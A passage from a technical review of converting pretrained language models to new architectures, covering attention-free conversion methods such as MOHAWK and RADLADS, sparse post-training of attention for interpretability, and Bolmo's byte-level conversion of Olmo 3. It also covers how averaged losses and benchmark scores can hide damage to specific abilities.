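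The ability most at risk is therefore recall, such as repeating a name or number from much earlier in the text, and the risk grows with the text's length. Arora and colleagues found in 2023 that recall accounted for most of the difference in perplexity between attention and several attention-free designs, although they trained those models from scratch. Self-distillation can't solve this, because a fixed-size state can't hold an unlimited number of facts, however it is trained. So engineers often keep ordinary attention in some layers. If a quarter of the layers keep it, the model stores only a quarter as many keys and values but can still look things up exactly.

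### Converting attention in stages

MOHAWK, which Bick and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces attention with state-space layers in three stages. Attention mixes tokens according to a table of weights, and a suitable state-space layer's effect can be written as a table too. In the first stage, each new layer learns to match the table of the attention layer it will replace. In the second, it learns to match the whole block's output, still using the original model's hidden states as input. The third stage assembles the new model, copies over the other weights and trains everything to match the original's predictions. The first model converted was Microsoft's 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5, which took 3 billion tokens.

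This order is another form of gradual change. Each new layer gets correct inputs until it works reasonably well, so it doesn't have to train on the faulty outputs of other half-trained layers.

Cost is the main reason for such conversions. In *LoLCATs Blog Part 2*, Zhang and Arora (2024) say they wanted efficient models of competitive quality, with at least 7 billion parameters, that they could create themselves. The LoLCATs team later converted the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Featherless AI's *RADLADS* estimates that training a state-of-the-art model from scratch just to test a new attention mechanism costs $5–10 million, and claims to make such experiments 250 times cheaper. In 2025, RADLADS converted Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, using 350 to 700 million tokens.

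These budgets are tiny compared with pretraining, but conversion can reduce performance. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026), which uses hybrid student models, says that despite extensive research, converted models often fail to match their originals on a range of tasks.

### Attention with most connections removed

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary attention but removes nearly all of its connections to make the model easier to understand. The method leaves exact lookup intact. It adds an on-off gate to each connection between two tokens, and the probability that a gate is open depends on the query and the key. If a token's attention weights on three others are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and only the first gate is open, the head passes on only 0.7 times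 the first value. A head can also close every gate and pass on nothing.

With all the gates open, the model is the same as the original, so the new design can express everything the old one could. Training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss below a target:

minimise (expected number of open gates) + λ · (loss − target)

The multiplier λ rises automatically when the loss is above the target, which gives prediction more weight in training, and falls when the loss is below it, so that training closes more gates. In one run, the loss spiked partway through, and the pressure to close gates eased until the model had recovered. The researchers also added a self-distillation term and found that it made training more stable.

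| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 nats of their targets. In the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, a head can make 2,080 connections, but on average only about five remained. Training on one GPU took a week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo, which used LoRA adapters.

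The target losses were slightly higher than the original losses, although Draye and colleagues describe this as sparsity "without sacrificing performance". For GPT-2, the true increase in loss is also probably larger than 0.02 nats, because the model trained on OpenWebText, and ordinary fine-tuning on that corpus lowered GPT-2 Small's loss by 0.09 nats in Baroni and colleagues' control. A comparison with an ordinarily fine-tuned GPT-2 might therefore show a gap closer to 0.1 nats, although the two experiments used texts of different lengths. This matters less for OLMo, which trained on its original pretraining data.

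In a smaller test that did include a control, the researchers fine-tuned a dense and a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B on 5 billion tokens of long documents. The dense version scored 91.8% and 92.5% on two tests of finding a fact in a long text, and the sparse version scored 91.9% and 92.2%. The researchers call this result preliminary, and both tests only require finding a single planted item, which is about the easiest case for sparse attention. Combining information from dozens of passages would be harder.

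The sparse models were much easier to analyse. In a task where GPT-2 has to copy a letter from earlier in the text, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the behaviour, compared with 61 in the original. Across all tasks, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Some reduction was inevitable, since the network had lost more than 99% of its connections.

The method also helps explain attention in Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs, which leave it unexplained. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Calculating which heads matter took minutes per graph instead of hours.

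Fine-tuning reorganised the model's computation. For anyone studying the original model, this is a bigger limitation than the need for fine-tuning, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, names as the method's main limitation. On two GPT-2 tasks, the most important heads in the sparse and original models overlapped by only 40–50%. Individual connections overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this and don't claim to preserve the original circuits. Their method produces a new model that behaves much like the original and is easier to explain.

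### From tokens to bytes

A tokenizer divides text into tokens before the model processes it, so the model has no direct access to the letters inside them. Minixhofer and colleagues made Bolmo by converting Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to read and write bytes, which for English are single characters. Running a large transformer on every byte would take at least four times as many steps as running it on tokens, so Bolmo groups the bytes into patches about the size of the old tokens.

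A small encoder reads the bytes, and a boundary predictor decides where each patch ends. The vector for the last byte of a patch goes into the original transformer, which processes patches as it used to process tokens. A small decoder then turns the results into predictions for the next byte.

In the first stage of training, the transformer stays frozen while the new parts learn to imitate the tokenizer and its vectors. If Olmo gives the token "cat" a probability of 0.2, the decoder's probabilities for its bytes should multiply to 0.2, for example 0.5 for "c", 0.8 for "a", and 0.5 for a "t" that ends the patch. This stage uses 9.8 billion tokens. In the second stage, all the weights train on another 39.3 billion, which is less than 1% of a typical pretraining run.

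The boundary predictor provides the clearest test of matched expressivity. A tokenizer uses later text to decide where a token ends, so it may make "cat" one token in "the cat sat" but keep "catalogue" whole. A predictor that has read only "the cat" can't tell whether the token ends there. Earlier byte models had this limitation, but Bolmo's predictor also sees the next byte when it reads a prompt. The table shows average scores for a 1-billion-parameter version after the first stage, compared with 59.3 for the original model.

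| Boundary predictor | Boundaries correct | Score | Score with the tokenizer's own boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the end of a token, sees only the past | 96.0% | 42.5 | 58.0 |
| Marks the start of the next token, sees only the past | 99.2% | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| Marks the end of a token, sees one byte ahead | 99.2% | 55.6 | 57.9 |

One byte of extra context raised the score by 13 points. With correct boundaries, the first and third designs perform equally well, so almost all of the difference comes from the context available to the predictor. Placing the boundary one byte late, at the start of the next token, avoids the guessing but gives the transformer patches that don't quite match the tokens it was trained on.

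The evidence that gradual change helps is weaker here than for LayerNorm. When the researchers skipped the first stage and trained everything at once for slightly longer, the model predicted text a little worse, but the gap narrowed during training and was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the first stage helps but isn't strictly necessary, and that its main benefit is letting them test designs quickly.

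The converted transformer also stayed close enough to the original that weight changes from further training of Olmo 3 could be added to it. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 further trained to follow instructions, subtracted the base model's transformer weights from its transformer weights, and added the difference to Bolmo. With no extra training, Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo 3's 66.9%.

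### Bolmo's mathematics

Bolmo lost 6.4 points in mathematics. Minixhofer attributes the drop to a recovery data mix with little mathematics in it. The paper includes an Olmo 3 that kept its tokenizer and was trained on the same 39.3 billion tokens of text, which makes it possible to check whether the switch to bytes caused the drop.

| Group of tests | Original Olmo 3 | Olmo 3, trained further | Bolmo |
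|---|---|---|---|
| Characters within words | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Other question answering and language tests | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

The control lost 5.5 points in mathematics with no change of architecture, so the conversion accounts for only about 0.9 of the 6.4 points lost. The recovery data is a plausible cause of the rest. The original checkpoint had already finished the later phases of Olmo's training, and the recovery data came mostly from the general pretraining mix, which returned the model to the kind of text used earlier in training. The paper also names a suboptimal training procedure as a possible cause, and no run tested a mix with more mathematics to separate the two explanations.

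The characters row is better evidence that coverage matters. The researchers added exercises such as spelling words and swapping letters, which made up about 0.04% of the data. The control improved by 15 points even though it still read tokens. Switching to bytes, an architecture change designed to help with the same problem, added only another 4.1. The researchers also found that without such exercises, byte models didn't acquire this skill in so short a training run.

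Bolmo does not directly test self-distillation. It used self-distillation in the first stage, while the transformer was frozen, then switched to ordinary next-byte prediction when the transformer's weights could change. Keeping self-distillation in the second stage might have preserved the model's mathematical ability, but it might also have had little effect, because there were few mathematical texts on which to compare predictions.

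### Damage that an average hides

Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test corpus depend on some rare ability, and a retrofit raises the loss on those tokens by 1 nat. The probability the model gives the right token falls by a factor of almost three wherever the ability matters, but the average loss rises by only 0.01 nats, less than the gap for any of the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm.

A model with linear attention could easily lose its recall this way, because most words in ordinary text are predictable from the last few sentences. The change would hardly affect loss on short passages, but it would show up in a test where the model has to retrieve a number from 50 pages earlier.

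GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had the opposite problem on The Pile, where a few sequences greatly raised its mean loss. The cause again seems to be text missing from its recovery data. When Baroni and colleagues removed every sequence containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters, the loss was 2.40, just 0.02 above the control's. The three smaller models had the same gap in their data but didn't fail like this, so such gaps don't always cause the problem.

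Averages over benchmarks can hide losses in the same way. The mean of Bolmo's six scores is 62.8, compared with 61.2 for the original Olmo 3, because a large gain on characters outweighs the losses elsewhere. Bolmo's average on the code benchmarks also rose, even though its first-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 49.0% to 40.6%. The code average rose because Bolmo solved more problems at least once in 16 attempts, which is little help to someone who runs the model once.

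Hauzenberger and colleagues propose a stricter standard for conversions. They count on how many tasks the converted model beats the original or ties with it within a tolerance, so a big gain on one task can't offset a loss on another. With a tolerance of one point, Bolmo wins or ties in three of the six groups against the original Olmo 3, and in all six against the version of Olmo 3 given the same extra training.

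Even that count depends on how finely you divide the tasks. In the last group, Bolmo is only 0.8 points behind the control overall, but on that group's questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, it scored 56.8 against the control's 63.1. The extra training had improved Olmo's score on those questions, so this loss, unlike the one in mathematics, seems to come from the conversion to bytes.
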